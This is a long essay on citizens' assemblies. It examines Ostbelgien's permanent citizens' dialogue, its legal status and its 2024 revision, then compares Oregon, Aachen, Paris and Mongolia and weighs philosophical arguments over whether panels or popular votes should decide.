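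In 2026 the commission would have had nothing to review even with plenty of money. Oregonians proposed nearly 90 initiatives for the November ballot. OPB's *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot* (2026) reports that only one was on track a few days before the July deadline, and that organisers of the others cited a lack of time, volunteers and funding. That one, which would have banned most killing of animals, then failed to qualify. This will be the first time since 1966 that Oregonians have no initiative to vote on, according to a commentary in News From The States (2026).

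A panel in Oregon can only respond to a question that someone else has put on the ballot, and those people need their own money and volunteers. Years without initiatives are rare, so this dependence on others threatens the review less than its finances do. The next general election after this one is in November 2028, and the commission will have until early July of that year to find the money for a panel.

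## A permanent citizens' council working with a parliament: Ostbelgien

Since 2019, the law in Ostbelgien has required at least one citizen panel a year on average. Parliament funds the panels, and a standing council of citizens chosen by lot organises them. In Oregon, by contrast, a panel can meet only if petitioners put a question on the ballot and donors pay for the review. Ostbelgien's panels send their recommendations to parliament without a popular vote, and parliament may refuse them as long as it explains why.

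Ostbelgien, officially the German-speaking Community, is the smallest of Belgium's federal units, with about 77,000 inhabitants in nine municipalities. It passes its own laws on health, education and several other subjects. Its parliament has 25 members, most of whom have another job. The law requires each citizen panel advising the parliament to have at least as many members.

### A law that every party voted for

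In autumn 2017 the parliament asked 20 randomly selected residents to discuss childcare. Later that year Oliver Paasch, who led the government, met David Van Reybrouck, a founder of the Belgian citizens' panel project G1000 and the author of a book calling for lotteries in political institutions. The G1000 then assembled 14 experts, who spent three days in July 2018 designing a permanent model. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps 2020), written by two of those experts, describes these events.

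The Christian Democrats, the largest opposition party, thought the plan went too far, while Vivant, an anti-system party, thought it did too little to make politicians act on the recommendations. In the debate on 25 February 2019, Vivant (2019) called a permanent dialogue a sensible idea in principle but said it did not trust the parliamentary majority at the time. Both parties still voted for the decree, as Belgium's federal units call their laws, and it passed unanimously.

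The unanimous vote came three months before elections, and Niessen and Reuchamps think opposing more participation then would have been politically risky. They also point out that residents had not asked for the scheme. Politicians and experts designed it without them, so the vote is poor evidence of public support.

### The Council, the assemblies and the secretariat

The permanent body is the Citizens' Council. Its 24 members are drawn by lottery from people who have already served on an assembly. Under the 2019 decree they served for 18 months, with a third of them replaced every six months. The Council chooses topics, words the question for each assembly, sets the programme and budget, appoints moderators and picks experts. Afterwards it tracks what politicians do with the recommendations. It decides by consensus or, if repeated attempts to reach one fail, by a two-thirds majority.

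The first Council, which met in September 2019, had no former assembly members to draw on. Each of the six party groups appointed one member, six more were drawn by lot from the childcare panel, and the other 12 came from the general population. Of the 1,000 residents invited, 115 accepted, which was about twice the usual rate according to Niessen and Reuchamps.

Each assembly has 25 to 50 members and works on a single topic. Organisers select members by a stratified lottery that balances age, gender, place of residence and social background. Anyone aged 16 or over on the register of residents or of foreigners can take part, so an assembly may include people who cannot vote for the parliament because of their age or citizenship. Politicians and judges cannot serve. The Council may also exclude someone with an exceptionally large personal interest in the topic, though that person can appeal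 to parliament's Bureau, where the party groups set the parliamentary agenda.

A permanent secretary on parliament's staff prepares the Council's decisions, organises the assemblies and reports on follow-up. The Council can give the secretary instructions, but parliament's secretary general makes the appointment. In 2019 the annual budget was 90,000 euros, and members received 64 euros for a meeting of up to four hours and 128 euros for a longer one. The Bureau has to approve the budget, so parliament could restrict the Council's funding, but it could not stop the assemblies altogether without changing the law.

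### One cycle, from the topic to the third public meeting

A cycle begins with a call for topics. Under the original decree, a proposal could come from two Council members, a party group, the government or 100 residents. It normally had to concern something the Community had power over. Under the official rules in Permanenter Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien's *Themenaufruf*, a topic should also be a problem to which an assembly can find several solutions, and it cannot be a yes-or-no or either-or question.

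That last rule would exclude every measure an Oregon panel has reviewed. A referendum needs a single text for voters to accept or reject, while a parliament can take up one idea, amend another and leave out a third. The first Council chose care as its topic in November 2019 and asked how conditions could improve for staff and the people they look after. The assembly began work in February 2020, and the pandemic soon interrupted it.

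Assembly members hear experts, discuss the question and try to agree on recommendations by consensus. If they can't, a recommendation needs a four-fifths majority, with at least four fifths of the members present. In an assembly of 50, at least 40 members must attend, and if exactly 40 do, 32 votes are enough. If all 50 attend, 11 opponents can block a recommendation. Members who vote against a recommendation that passes can attach their reasons to it.

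The four-fifths rule is demanding. Under it, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly could not have recommended abortion without restriction as to reasons, because only 64 per cent of members were in favour. The Convention on the Constitution backed same-sex marriage by 79 votes to 19, with one member expressing no opinion, and would have met the threshold only if that member was left out of the count. Niessen and Reuchamps consider deadlock unlikely, since panels often reach very high levels of agreement. They may be right about care or housing, but on morally divisive questions the rule could leave parliament with only uncontroversial recommendations.

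Parliament's part of the cycle has four steps:

1. The Bureau sends the recommendations to the responsible committee, which holds a public meeting. A delegation from the assembly presents them and discusses them with committee members and ministers.
2. The committee and the ministers write an opinion on each recommendation, stating whether and how they intend to carry it out. They must give separate reasons for each one they reject.
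3. The committee presents its opinion at a second public meeting and discusses it with assembly members.
4. Within a year of the second meeting, the committee holds a third one to report on progress. Until then the secretariat keeps the Council informed.

The second step is parliament's duty to respond. Irish ministers had only promised to answer their Assembly, and they left some of its reports waiting. Ostbelgien's parliament would break its own law if it did the same. But the decree sets no penalty for a late or weak answer, and it leaves the committee to judge whether its own reasons are good enough.

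The duty to give reasons also applies only to rejections, so a committee could accept a recommendation in name and adopt a much weaker version without having to explain why. The third meeting offers some protection, since the people who wrote the recommendation can ask in public what became of it.

### Why parliament has the last word

Belgium's constitution does not allow a citizens' assembly to make law, as Clarenne (2023) explains in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*. Under Article 33, public bodies may exercise power only in the ways the constitution lays down, and no provision lets unelected citizens introduce, amend or vote on laws. Lawyers read Article 42 as forbidding binding instructions to elected representatives. Parliament would therefore need a constitutional amendment before it could make an assembly's recommendations binding.

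It is less clear whether citizens may oblige parliament to debate and answer them. In December 2020, the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation, considered a Walloon proposal modelled on Ostbelgien's decree. It found that the proposal did not create a new way of exercising public power, because the panels would have had no real power to decide and the Walloon parliament would not have had to debate their recommendations. It applied the same reasoning to a federal bill in 2022.

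Ostbelgien's decree passes the first test but arguably fails the second, because it requires a debate and a reasoned answer. This requirement is the strongest link between the council and the parliament, and also the one most open to legal challenge. The decree's sponsors avoided asking the Council of State for an opinion, and a legal scholar whom Clarenne cites writes that they feared a destructive one.

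A reasonable defence of the decree is that the duty takes up a few committee meetings and leaves members free to reach any conclusion, and that the citizens have no role in the legislative procedure itself. Clarenne considers this defence tenable but thinks the doubts are so serious that a constitutional amendment should settle them.

Parliament could also move the duty into its rules of procedure. The Brussels and Walloon parliaments use such rules for their mixed committees of elected members and citizens chosen by lot. The move would avoid some of the legal problems, but a parliament can change its own rules at any time. The Council of State has described such an obligation as an order that an assembly gives itself and still controls.

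Belgian legal doctrine has objected more to popular votes than to panels. In 1985 the Council of State opposed even advisory referendums, because representatives would feel bound by a vote of the whole population. Clarenne argues that this objection doesn't apply to the citizens' dialogue, since an assembly is only a sample. Panels are easier to defend in Belgian law because they involve no popular vote, although critics elsewhere often criticize panels for lacking one.

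### What parliament changed after five years

Five years after the decree, parliament revised it with the support of all party groups. The research team that observes the model describes the main changes in *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). Stephan Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster BRF, reported on the vote.

| | 2019 decree | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
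| Number of assemblies | One to three a year | Five per legislature, or about one a year |
| Topics from the public | At least 100 supporters | No minimum |
| Topics from the Bureau | No right to propose | May propose topics, with some guarantee that the Council picks one |
| Terms on the Council | 18 months, with a third replaced every six months | Length tied to the assemblies |

Residents had rarely managed to collect 100 signatures, so the threshold kept out most of their ideas. One reason for cutting the number of assemblies was that staff and Council members found it hard to follow up several sets of recommendations at once. The original decree allowed up to 15 assemblies in a five-year legislature, but the Council had organised only six by January 2025.

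The Bureau's new role matters more, but the two accounts of it differ. According to Velghe and colleagues, at least one of the chosen topics must now come from the Bureau. Pesch reported that the Bureau would be able to propose topics and the Council would choose from three proposals. Both could be right if the Bureau offers three topics and the Council has to take one of them.

Neither account makes clear how often the Council must accept a Bureau topic. If it must accept one per legislature, it still controls the other four. If it must accept one every year, the Bureau would supply nearly all the topics, because there is only about one assembly a year. The first reading is more plausible, since parliament had little reason to make it easier for residents to propose topics that the Council could hardly ever choose, but only the wording of the amended decree can confirm it.

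Parliament wanted advice on subjects it was about to discuss, and a panel is more likely to influence a decision that politicians haven't made yet. Velghe and colleagues see that advantage but think researchers should watch how much control parliament gains over the agenda. A government that dislikes a subject has less to fear from a panel if politicians help to choose the question.

### From a recommendation to a scholarship

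The care assembly made 14 recommendations, including one to reduce the cost of training for nursing students. The Community later created scholarships for occupations short of staff, including nursing. Recipients must repay the scholarship if they later practise the occupation outside Ostbelgien. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies, presents the scholarships as a response to the recommendation and reports that the government is expanding them.

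The assembly had identified the cost of training as an obstacle, and the government added the condition that subsidised students stay in the region. That was a sensible division of labour, but a region short of nurses had good reason to subsidise their training anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the assembly influenced the decision. The same is true of the pay rise of about 12 per cent for care workers. The assembly had asked for attractive working conditions, but the government had its own reasons to offer them after a pandemic.

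A recommendation from the second assembly, on inclusive education, is easier to trace to legislation. In 2022 parliament passed a law creating an advisory board for people with disabilities, and the government appointed its members in April 2023.

Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* also credits citizens' panels with a ban on smartphones in schools. One panel proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later one wanted a total ban, which took effect in 2025. Other European school systems were restricting phones in the same period, so the panels may have hastened a decision that was likely anyway.

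### Forty-one recommendations, out of how many?

By the end of the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, the first four assemblies, on care, inclusive education, affordable housing and digitalisation, had all reached their third public meeting. Parliament adopted 41 of their recommendations in full or in modified form, according to the official count. Seven came from the care assembly, 20 from the housing assembly and 14 from the other two combined.

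*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* does not give the total number of recommendations from the four assemblies, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 41. Both figures are available only for the care assembly, at seven out of 14 recommendations. That is slightly below what authorities achieved in most of the OECD's cases with data.

The count has other weaknesses. "In modified form" could mean anything from a change of wording to a much weaker measure, and the parliament's own committees reported the results. Velghe and colleagues add that early assemblies often recommended things that already existed to some degree, or wrote recommendations too vague to turn into law. A committee can easily agree to something the government is already doing.

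Later assemblies learned to explain the purpose of each recommendation, so that politicians could pursue the idea even when the exact wording was unworkable. This probably makes recommendations more useful, but it also gives politicians more freedom to decide what the citizens meant.

The fifth assembly discussed the integration of immigrants. When parliament debated the assembly's recommendations, José Grommes, a member for Paasch's party, said that they could not all be implemented as written and that politicians should be open about compromises, according to BRF. Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist member who had taken part in the citizens' dialogue, said that the year allowed for implementation was not always long enough and that she wanted the government to keep reporting after that year ended.

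The sixth assembly discussed the skills of school students. The seventh met in November 2025 and discussed how politicians could make life in old age attractive and enriching. The committees had an opinion on its recommendations ready for a meeting on 4 March 2026. At its next recorded discussion, one committee still had to write and vote on a conclusion to recommendation 8 (minutes in Parliament of the German-speaking Community, *Sitzung vom 2. April 2026*, 2026). If the original timetable still applies, the progress meeting is due by March 2027. Until then it is too early to judge what the assembly has achieved.

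### Could a powerful interest capture the panels?

There is more reason to influence a panel with a legal link to parliament than one that politicians can ignore. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, examined this risk of capture in Ostbelgien, defining capture as deliberate influence that harms the general public. A company would be capturing an assembly if it secretly got its own consultant appointed as the neutral expert, but not if it openly argued its case.

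Theorists disagree about whether panels are easier to capture than parliaments. Panel members don't need campaign donations, they serve briefly, and no single member matters as much as a minister or party leader. But voters can't punish them for doing a lobbyist's bidding, and hardly anyone knows who they are. Panels also rely on moderators, experts and staff to help members discuss an unfamiliar subject, and outsiders could influence a panel through any of them.

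Junius interviewed 17 people between March and May 2023. Ten had served on an assembly, four had served on the Council, two had helped design the model, and one worked for the parliamentary administration. He asked about possible routes for capture before, during and after an assembly.

### The secretariat's unplanned power

The designers gave the Council control of the agenda because they saw the choice of topic as especially open to manipulation. But Council members told Junius that in practice they usually followed the secretariat, whose staff had more experience. Members met about once a month for a small fee and found it hard to make big decisions in a setting that was new to them.

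The secretariat draws up a shortlist of experts and the Council has the final say, but at the time of the interviews the Council had always accepted the list. One Council member said it would be very difficult to notice if the secretariat manipulated the selection, and that "much of the process relies on trust". Nobody accused the staff of abusing that trust. The interviewee from the administration was uncomfortable having so much subtle power and was glad that both the Council and parliament kept watch.

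The Council had also handed the follow-up of recommendations to the secretariat, because members had neither the time nor the energy for it. This puts the secretariat's staff in an awkward position, because they work for parliament and also tell the Council whether parliament and the government are keeping their promises. Even honest staff might hesitate to write a harsh report about their employer.

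### Tired members and missing journalists

Assembly members are supposed to defend their recommendations before parliament, but by then many no longer wanted to take part. Junius found that the same small group, mostly older and highly educated men, tended to turn up. A lottery with quotas had produced a varied assembly, but the quotas didn't apply to which members met the politicians. Anyone who wanted to influence the outcome at that stage would have had fewer people to persuade.

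Some members also trusted politicians to know which recommendations would work. This trust may be justified where many residents know their representatives personally, but it is less helpful in Council members, whose job includes checking whether politicians pick only the recommendations they like.

The model attracted international attention when it began, but journalists, even in the regional press, have since written little about the assemblies' discussions or recommendations. This weakens the duty to respond, which relies more on embarrassment than on law. If few people outside the committee room hear why a recommendation was rejected, a politician who gives a poor reason risks little embarrassment.

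Civil servants also have considerable influence. They told the interviewee from the administration that there were too many recommendations to carry out and that they often had to guess what the citizens had intended. A ministry can therefore change a proposal a good deal even if nobody has tried to take control of it.

### How the separate bodies protect each other

Junius is more optimistic about the division of power. The Council, the assembly, the secretariat and parliament can each object to what the others do, so an outsider would usually have to influence more than one of them. He calls this a separation of powers and thinks other panels could copy it.

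His best example is a moderator, a private consultant who ran the assembly's discussions alone. Assembly members and academic observers complained that he steered the discussion too much and was not neutral enough. The secretariat held a meeting to hear all sides, and the organisers then replaced him. The complaints procedure worked, but his manner had been obvious to everyone in the room. A moderator who quietly favoured one side might have kept the job, and one assembly member told Junius that subtle manipulation would be very hard to spot.

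The rules let the Council exclude people with a strong personal interest, but it had never done so when Junius did his research. Organisers may never have needed to, or nobody may have looked closely enough at members' interests to find a reason.

### What 17 interviews can establish

Junius interviewed a convenience sample of people he could reach who were willing to talk. Members willing to give a researcher an hour may well be more committed to the project than those who are not. He interviewed no politicians, lobbyists, experts or moderators, who would be the most likely to know of an attempt at capture. Most of his interviewees had hardly thought about the danger of capture before he asked.

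The interviews therefore can't show how often capture happens, and Junius doesn't claim they do. He studied how vulnerable to capture the model seemed to people inside it. The finding about the secretariat is more convincing than one would expect from a sample this size, because Council members and the official described the same pattern, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

It may be partly out of date, though. In January 2025 Velghe and colleagues described a more active Council that regularly arranged informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, and sent representatives to committee meetings to follow progress. Members may have gained confidence since 2023. The two studies may also differ because the 2025 team includes Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped design the model and are likely to be better informed about it than an outsider, but also more attached to it.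 Regular private meetings with ministers also carry a risk that Council members who come to know politicians well may find it harder to criticise them.

### Aachen, Paris and Mongolia

The German city of Aachen, just across the border, adopted a permanent citizens' assembly in March 2022, modelled on Ostbelgien's. Compared with Ostbelgien, Aachen gives residents a larger role in suggesting topics and politicians a larger role in choosing them. *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen* describes the first round, in 2023. Residents submitted 58 topics, and 17 received the 125 supporting votes needed to advance. A supporting body of citizens and politicians cut these to six. The Citizens' Forum, a committee of ten city councillors and seven other citizens, then chose the future of the city centre as a place to shop over subjects such as affordable rents and homelessness. The city sent 3,500 invitations,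 367 people volunteered, and 56 of them served.

Aachen's public support votes let many more people influence the agenda than a council of 24 does, but well-organised groups can collect 125 votes more easily than isolated residents. A committee made up mostly of councillors also makes the final choice. In Ostbelgien before the revision, politicians could suggest a topic but not vote on it, apart from the members the parties had appointed to the first Council.

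Paris also has a standing citizens' assembly, and *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* lists the city among those that have adapted the Ostbelgien model. Paris and Aachen each attached their assembly to the city council, which can decide on local services and spending but, unlike Ostbelgien's parliament, can't pass laws.

Junius notes that Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll as a step in amending the constitution. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to hear evidence and discuss it, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to agree on recommendations, because the poll measures how their opinions changed. Ostbelgien's four-fifths rule, by contrast, filters out proposals on which members remain divided.

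The Mongolian requirement also applies at an earlier stage. Mongolia's politicians have to consult a panel before they can change the constitution, while Ostbelgien's parliament can pass any law without consulting citizens and only has to answer them after they have made recommendations. However, a requirement to hold a poll does not oblige a government to follow the result. A government that has already made up its mind could treat the poll as a formality unless it also had to explain publicly any departure from the result.

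## Who has the right to decide: the arguments over panels and popular votes

In Ireland, Oregon and Ostbelgien, a panel never makes the final decision. Some political theorists think it should, because its members have studied a question that most voters have barely looked at. Others worry that even an advisory panel weakens democracy if people simply do what it recommends.

The disagreement over who should decide is sharpest when a panel and an electorate reach opposite conclusions. In Oregon, 21 of 24 panel members opposed Measure 73, which proposed longer prison sentences, and 57 per cent of voters then approved it. Whether such a measure should become law depends on what gives a decision its authority.

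### The case for giving a panel authority

The argument for panels runs as follows:

1. A panel chosen by lot resembles the public.
2. Its members study and discuss the question under good conditions.
3. Its conclusion is therefore roughly what the public would conclude under the same conditions.
4. What an informed public would conclude should count for more than what the public happens to think now.

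The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* treats the changes in participants' opinions as the conclusions the public would reach if it had a chance to become better informed. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, says that such a result has "recommending force". It gives voters and politicians a reason to agree with it but doesn't oblige them to.

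In a 2011 deliberative poll on pensions in Japan, the share of participants who favoured replacing the state scheme with individually invested accounts fell from 69 per cent before the discussions to 29 per cent afterwards. Fishkin argues that a government has more reason to follow opinion once people have thought about the risk of investing for their own retirement.

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that assemblies chosen by lot should make laws. She says a group with varied experience often finds better answers than a more uniform group of able people. She also thinks a lottery distributes political office more equally than elections, which favour people with money, confidence and connections. Under her proposal, citizens outside the assembly could still make proposals and call referendums.

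An equal chance of office is a weak form of equality in a large country. If an assembly of 500 replaced all its members every year in a country of 10 million adults, it would fill 30,000 seats over 60 years, giving each adult about a 0.3 per cent chance of ever serving. Local panels would raise that chance, but nearly everyone would still be left out of the decision on any particular law.

The sentencing panel is stronger evidence of what an informed public would think than its size suggests. If an informed public would split evenly, a random group of 24 would contain 21 or more opponents only about once in 7,000 draws. But that calculation assumes the members formed their views independently, and they spent five days in one room with the same witnesses. A persuasive member or a weak advocate could have moved many of them at once. A second panel with different members, moderators and witnesses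 would be a much better check than a larger first panel.

Even a perfect estimate of informed opinion would not give a panel the right to decide. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation after reading the evidence still has to ask for consent. The panel's result is a good reason for the public to reconsider, which supports Fishkin's claim. Landemore's claim also requires the public to authorise the assembly beforehand, much as it authorises a parliament, and to keep some means of overruling it.

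### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects giving panels such power in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). The book develops the argument of her 2015 article that using panels widely to shape policy would make a democracy less legitimate. She thinks people govern themselves only if they can accept the laws they live under as their own, so a law's supporters owe reasons to everyone who has to obey it, including those they consider badly mistaken.

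Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, asks where a panel's authority comes from. If it comes from making good decisions, the panel need not resemble the public. Experts might do better, and so might a panel that added well-informed foreigners or excluded people with a known bias. If it comes from resembling the public, deliberation is a problem, because it changes members' opinions and so makes them less like the public.

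That is a real difficulty, though supporters of panels can fairly say that they want a reasonable amount of both qualities. A change of opinion also matters less when people can see what caused it. If a panel publishes the evidence that changed its members' minds, others can judge whether it would have changed theirs.

Lafont's central objection concerns people who defer blindly to a panel. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines blind deference more narrowly than everyday usage does. A person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make herself, on reflection and with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about pensions and follows a party that shares her values does not.

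On this definition, believing that a panel is probably right isn't enough. Lafont gives the example of a majority that favours allowing gene editing of human embryos. People might support it because they think it harmless, or because they think the benefits outweigh serious risks. Someone who accepts the verdict without the reasoning can obey it but can't make it her own, because she can't tell what else she has committed herself to, such as accepting risks to a few people for the benefit of many.

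Panel members usually still disagree after hearing the same evidence. Lafont concludes that unless a panel is unanimous, an outsider has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust a chamber of commerce that advises the opposite, and she doesn't know which of the two the panel's majority resembles until she checks.

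This goes too far. Suppose an outsider has no idea how her values compare with other people's. If 21 of 24 people drawn from the same public came to oppose a measure, the chance that she would have come to oppose it too is around 85 per cent on a standard estimate. After a vote of 13 to 11, the chance would be only about 54 per cent. Both figures assume that the panel was a fair sample and that another panel would have voted the same way.

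Lafont accepts similar reasoning elsewhere. In reply to the political theorist Robert Goodin, she considers a citizen who goes along with majorities because of a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. Someone who follows a lopsided panel for the same reason doesn't seem to be deferring blindly either.

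The objection is much stronger for people who know that their values are unusual. A member of a small religious community can't assume that she would have sided with the panel's majority on embryo research, however large it was. She has to examine the panel's reasons, and then, as Lafont points out, she is trusting her own judgment rather than the panel's.

### Panels as a source people can trust

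In a chapter of the 2012 book *Deliberative Systems*, Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren note that even the most active citizens are passive about nearly all the decisions that affect them, because nobody has time to follow more than a few. They distinguish bad passivity, which comes from ignorance or disaffection, from good passivity, in which a person has sound reasons to let somebody else handle a matter.

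They would trust a panel only if it is representative, excludes people with a vested interest, deliberates well enough to become competent, and reaches agreement. Excluding people with a vested interest offers some protection against capture, though Ostbelgien's experience suggests that someone has to check for such interests. Interest groups can still present their case to the panel, as lawyers do to a jury.

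MacKenzie and Warren argue that the closer a panel comes to consensus, the more sense it makes for other people to rely on it. A split panel is a sign that the question is contentious and that the public should look into it themselves. This answers much of Lafont's worry about disagreement, because it means outsiders should trust a panel only when they are fairly likely to agree with it.

Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, distinguish two ways people can rely on a panel. It is an information proxy when people use its findings to make up their own minds, and a decision proxy when they adopt its verdict. They reserve the second role mainly for panels that reach a consensus or a large majority. Lafont accepts information proxies. She wants panels to give voters the key facts and the best reasons on each side,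 and she thinks a divided modern society will always need such help.

She worries about decision proxies partly because they could make public support look stronger than it is. She imagines a proposal that wins 80 per cent instead of 65 because people with no opinion of their own followed a panel. Opponents would then face what looked like overwhelming public support. If those followers would otherwise have stayed at home, the shift would require 75 of them for every 100 voters who had made up their own minds. That is a great deal of deference, and the approval of Measure 73 suggests that voters don't automatically defer to a panel.

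However, Warren and Gastil report experimental evidence that voters who read the panel's statement on Measure 73 became less certain how to vote and more likely to feel that they needed further information. For those readers, at least, the statement led them to think more instead of replacing their own thinking.

MacKenzie and Warren also propose using panels for questions on which the public has not yet formed an opinion. A government agency may have to set rules for a new technology before most people have heard of it, when an open consultation mainly attracts organised interests. A panel can warn the agency about objections the public is likely to raise later. Their example is a panel in British Columbia on biobanks, which store human tissue and genetic data for research. No one outside such a panel has to defer to it, so Lafont's objection hardly applies.

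### The case for a popular vote

Supporters of popular votes start from equality among the people who will have to obey:

1. Everyone subject to a law has an equal claim to a say in making it.
2. In a referendum, each voter has one vote of equal weight.
3. A panel gives a say only to its members.
4. An important rule therefore needs a popular vote before it binds everyone.

The premises do not support so strong a conclusion, because people also have an equal vote when they elect a parliament. The argument favours a referendum mainly where representatives have a stake of their own, as they do in election rules, or where a decision will bind later parliaments. Voting also excludes some people who have to obey the result, such as the foreign residents and 16-year-olds who can serve on Ostbelgien's assemblies.

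The most common objection to referendums is that voters know too little. MacKenzie and Warren note that many ballot questions are too complex for voters to judge without help, and that Californians face more of them than they can reasonably handle. Someone who votes Yes because she has misread the question has little say in the decision, even though her vote counts equally. However, if low information justified taking the decision away from voters, it would also justify abolishing elections. Lafont points out that people also choose governments by secret ballot without having to study anything first.

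A yes-or-no ballot causes trouble even when everyone is well informed. Suppose voters could have no new rule, a moderate rule or a strict one, and rank them like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Strict | Moderate | None |
| 25% | Moderate | Strict | None |
| 40% | None | Moderate | Strict |

The moderate rule would beat the strict one by 65 to 35 and beat having no rule by 60 to 40. But if the ballot offers only the strict rule, it passes with 60 per cent, although 65 per cent of voters would have preferred the moderate one. If instead the voters whose first choice is the moderate rule like the strict rule least, the strict rule loses by 65 to 35, even though 60 per cent preferred the moderate rule to none.

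Whoever writes the question can decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind. In Ireland the government wrote it, and in Oregon a measure's sponsors do. Voters with equal votes still don't have an equal say if a minister chooses the only option on offer. Letting a panel choose or test the wording would reduce the question writer's power, as would a ballot with more than two options.

Referendums also give equal weight to people with very unequal stakes. A vote on longer prison sentences matters far more to someone awaiting trial than to most voters. Lafont argues that a majority can't legitimately settle questions of fundamental rights merely by being a majority. People who lose in court at least receive written reasons, which they can challenge later, while people who lose a secret ballot receive only the vote count. Fishkin objects that few people ever bring a case, so most have to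 live with court rulings they had no part in.

A panel doesn't solve this problem by itself. A random group of 24 has about a 29 per cent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population. Quotas can guarantee a seat for such a minority, but the minority can still lose the vote.

Lafont's objection to blind deference supports referendums less than it might seem to. She says that accepting whatever a popular majority decides, simply because it is the majority, is just as blind as accepting whatever a panel decides. The advantage of a referendum lies in the campaign before the vote, when each side has to win over the people who will live under the result, and those people can answer back. A campaign that consists of misleading advertisements loses much of that advantage.

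### When the sequence combines the weaknesses

Holding a panel before a popular vote is supposed to combine careful study with an equal say for every voter. It can do both only if voters hear what the panel found, weigh its reasons, and vote on a text that the panel examined.

Lafont sees a weakness in the first of these conditions. If voters must approve a panel's recommendation but don't know its reasons, they vote on the same uninformed opinions they would have had without the panel, and its work is wasted. British Columbia's second vote, in 2009, may be an example. Warren and Gastil think support fell because people had forgotten the assembly by then, though other things had changed too.

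Voters can also follow a panel too readily. Suppose a panel endorses a proposal that 45 per cent of voters would support on their own judgment. If about 9 per cent of voters, drawn proportionally from both sides, adopt the panel's verdict instead, the proposal passes. A few dozen panel members can therefore decide a close contest while the result appears to come from millions of voters. Any bias in who accepted the invitation to join the panel also carries over into the result, and that bias becomes harder to challenge because a majority has apparently approved the outcome.

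When a panel's proposal goes to a popular vote, it can become unclear who is responsible for the outcome. Panel members may take a risk because voters can correct them, while voters assume that the panel has checked the details. A government that changed the wording before the vote can blame either the panel or the voters.

Each extra stage also gives opponents of change another chance to stop it. If a panel, a parliament and an electorate each had an independent 70 per cent chance of approving a proposal, only about a third of proposals would pass all three. That may be sensible caution for a constitution, but it is a poor arrangement where delay is dangerous, because it favours leaving things as they are.

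These failures call for different remedies. Publicity helps when voters haven't heard of a panel, but it makes matters worse if they already follow panels unthinkingly. Oregon's format partly addresses both problems by sending every voter the arguments of both the majority and the minority, but it doesn't fix a badly written question.

### Twenty-one panellists against 57 per cent of voters

The strongest version of the case for panels implies that the sentencing measure should fail, because 21 of 24 informed citizens opposed it. Landemore's position doesn't commit her to that. She has in mind much larger assemblies, and she would let citizens call a referendum against them. The public would also have authorised those assemblies in advance, whereas nobody gave this panel the power to decide.

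On Fishkin's view, the result would stand, but legislators would have good reason to reconsider the measure. MacKenzie and Warren's advice is mainly for the period before the vote. Because seven eighths of the panel agreed, people with no view of their own would have had good grounds for voting No. Their theory gives no reason to overturn the result afterward.

Lafont would also let the vote stand, unless the measure violated fundamental rights, in which case the people affected could go to court. She thinks a panel that disagrees with the public is especially useful to a minority that has always lost. The minority can point to ordinary people who came round to its view after hearing the evidence, and the majority is then obliged to answer. Opponents of the measure could cite the 21 to 3 result in the next campaign.

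The philosopher Philip Pettit would rather not hold such a vote. In Lafont's account, he argues that one horrific crime by an offender who had received a light sentence can produce a demand for harsher penalties that benefit nobody. He would have a commission of experts and representative citizens oversee sentencing. Lafont replies that this only postpones the argument and invites a backlash. She says most Europeans reject the death penalty so firmly that no politician could easily bring it back, and she credits this to a settled public opinion that no commission could create.

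An online experiment that Warren and Gastil describe suggests that opinion on the real Measure 73 was not settled. About two thirds of people who had read nothing or only the official information favoured the measure, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read the panel's statement. If that difference lasted until polling day, many Yes voters might have voted No had they read the statement, though voters are entitled to skip the pamphlet.

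On balance the vote should stand. The panel provides strong evidence that the decision may be a mistake, but of the two, only the electorate has the authority to make it. The state could still take the warning seriously by writing a rule in advance. If three quarters of a panel oppose a measure that voters narrowly approve, for example, the rule could require the legislature to convene a second panel within a few years and hold another vote if that panel agrees with the first. This would let a small group reopen a question but not settle it. It would do little for people sentenced in the meantime, so the more irreversible harm a measure could do, the stronger the case for a delay before the first vote takes effect.

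### What people are willing to accept

Lafont insists that surveys can't show whether the public should go along with a decision, since people may accept an unfair procedure or reject a fair one. Public acceptance still matters in practice, because a government has trouble enforcing a rule that most people consider illegitimate. Philosophical arguments can't show whether a decision will gain that acceptance.

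People seem to prefer panels that advise to panels that decide. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, in which researchers vary several features of an imaginary institution at random and infer from people's choices which ones matter to them. In all three countries, respondents were very reluctant to give panels decision-making power or much autonomy. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large number of members or a large majority behind each recommendation. Support for powerful panels was higher among people who had taken part in one, and among those who trusted other citizens but not politicians.

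The demand for large majorities fits MacKenzie and Warren's advice to trust a panel more the closer it comes to consensus. It also suggests that a vote of 13 to 11 would have little influence on the public, however good the discussion was.

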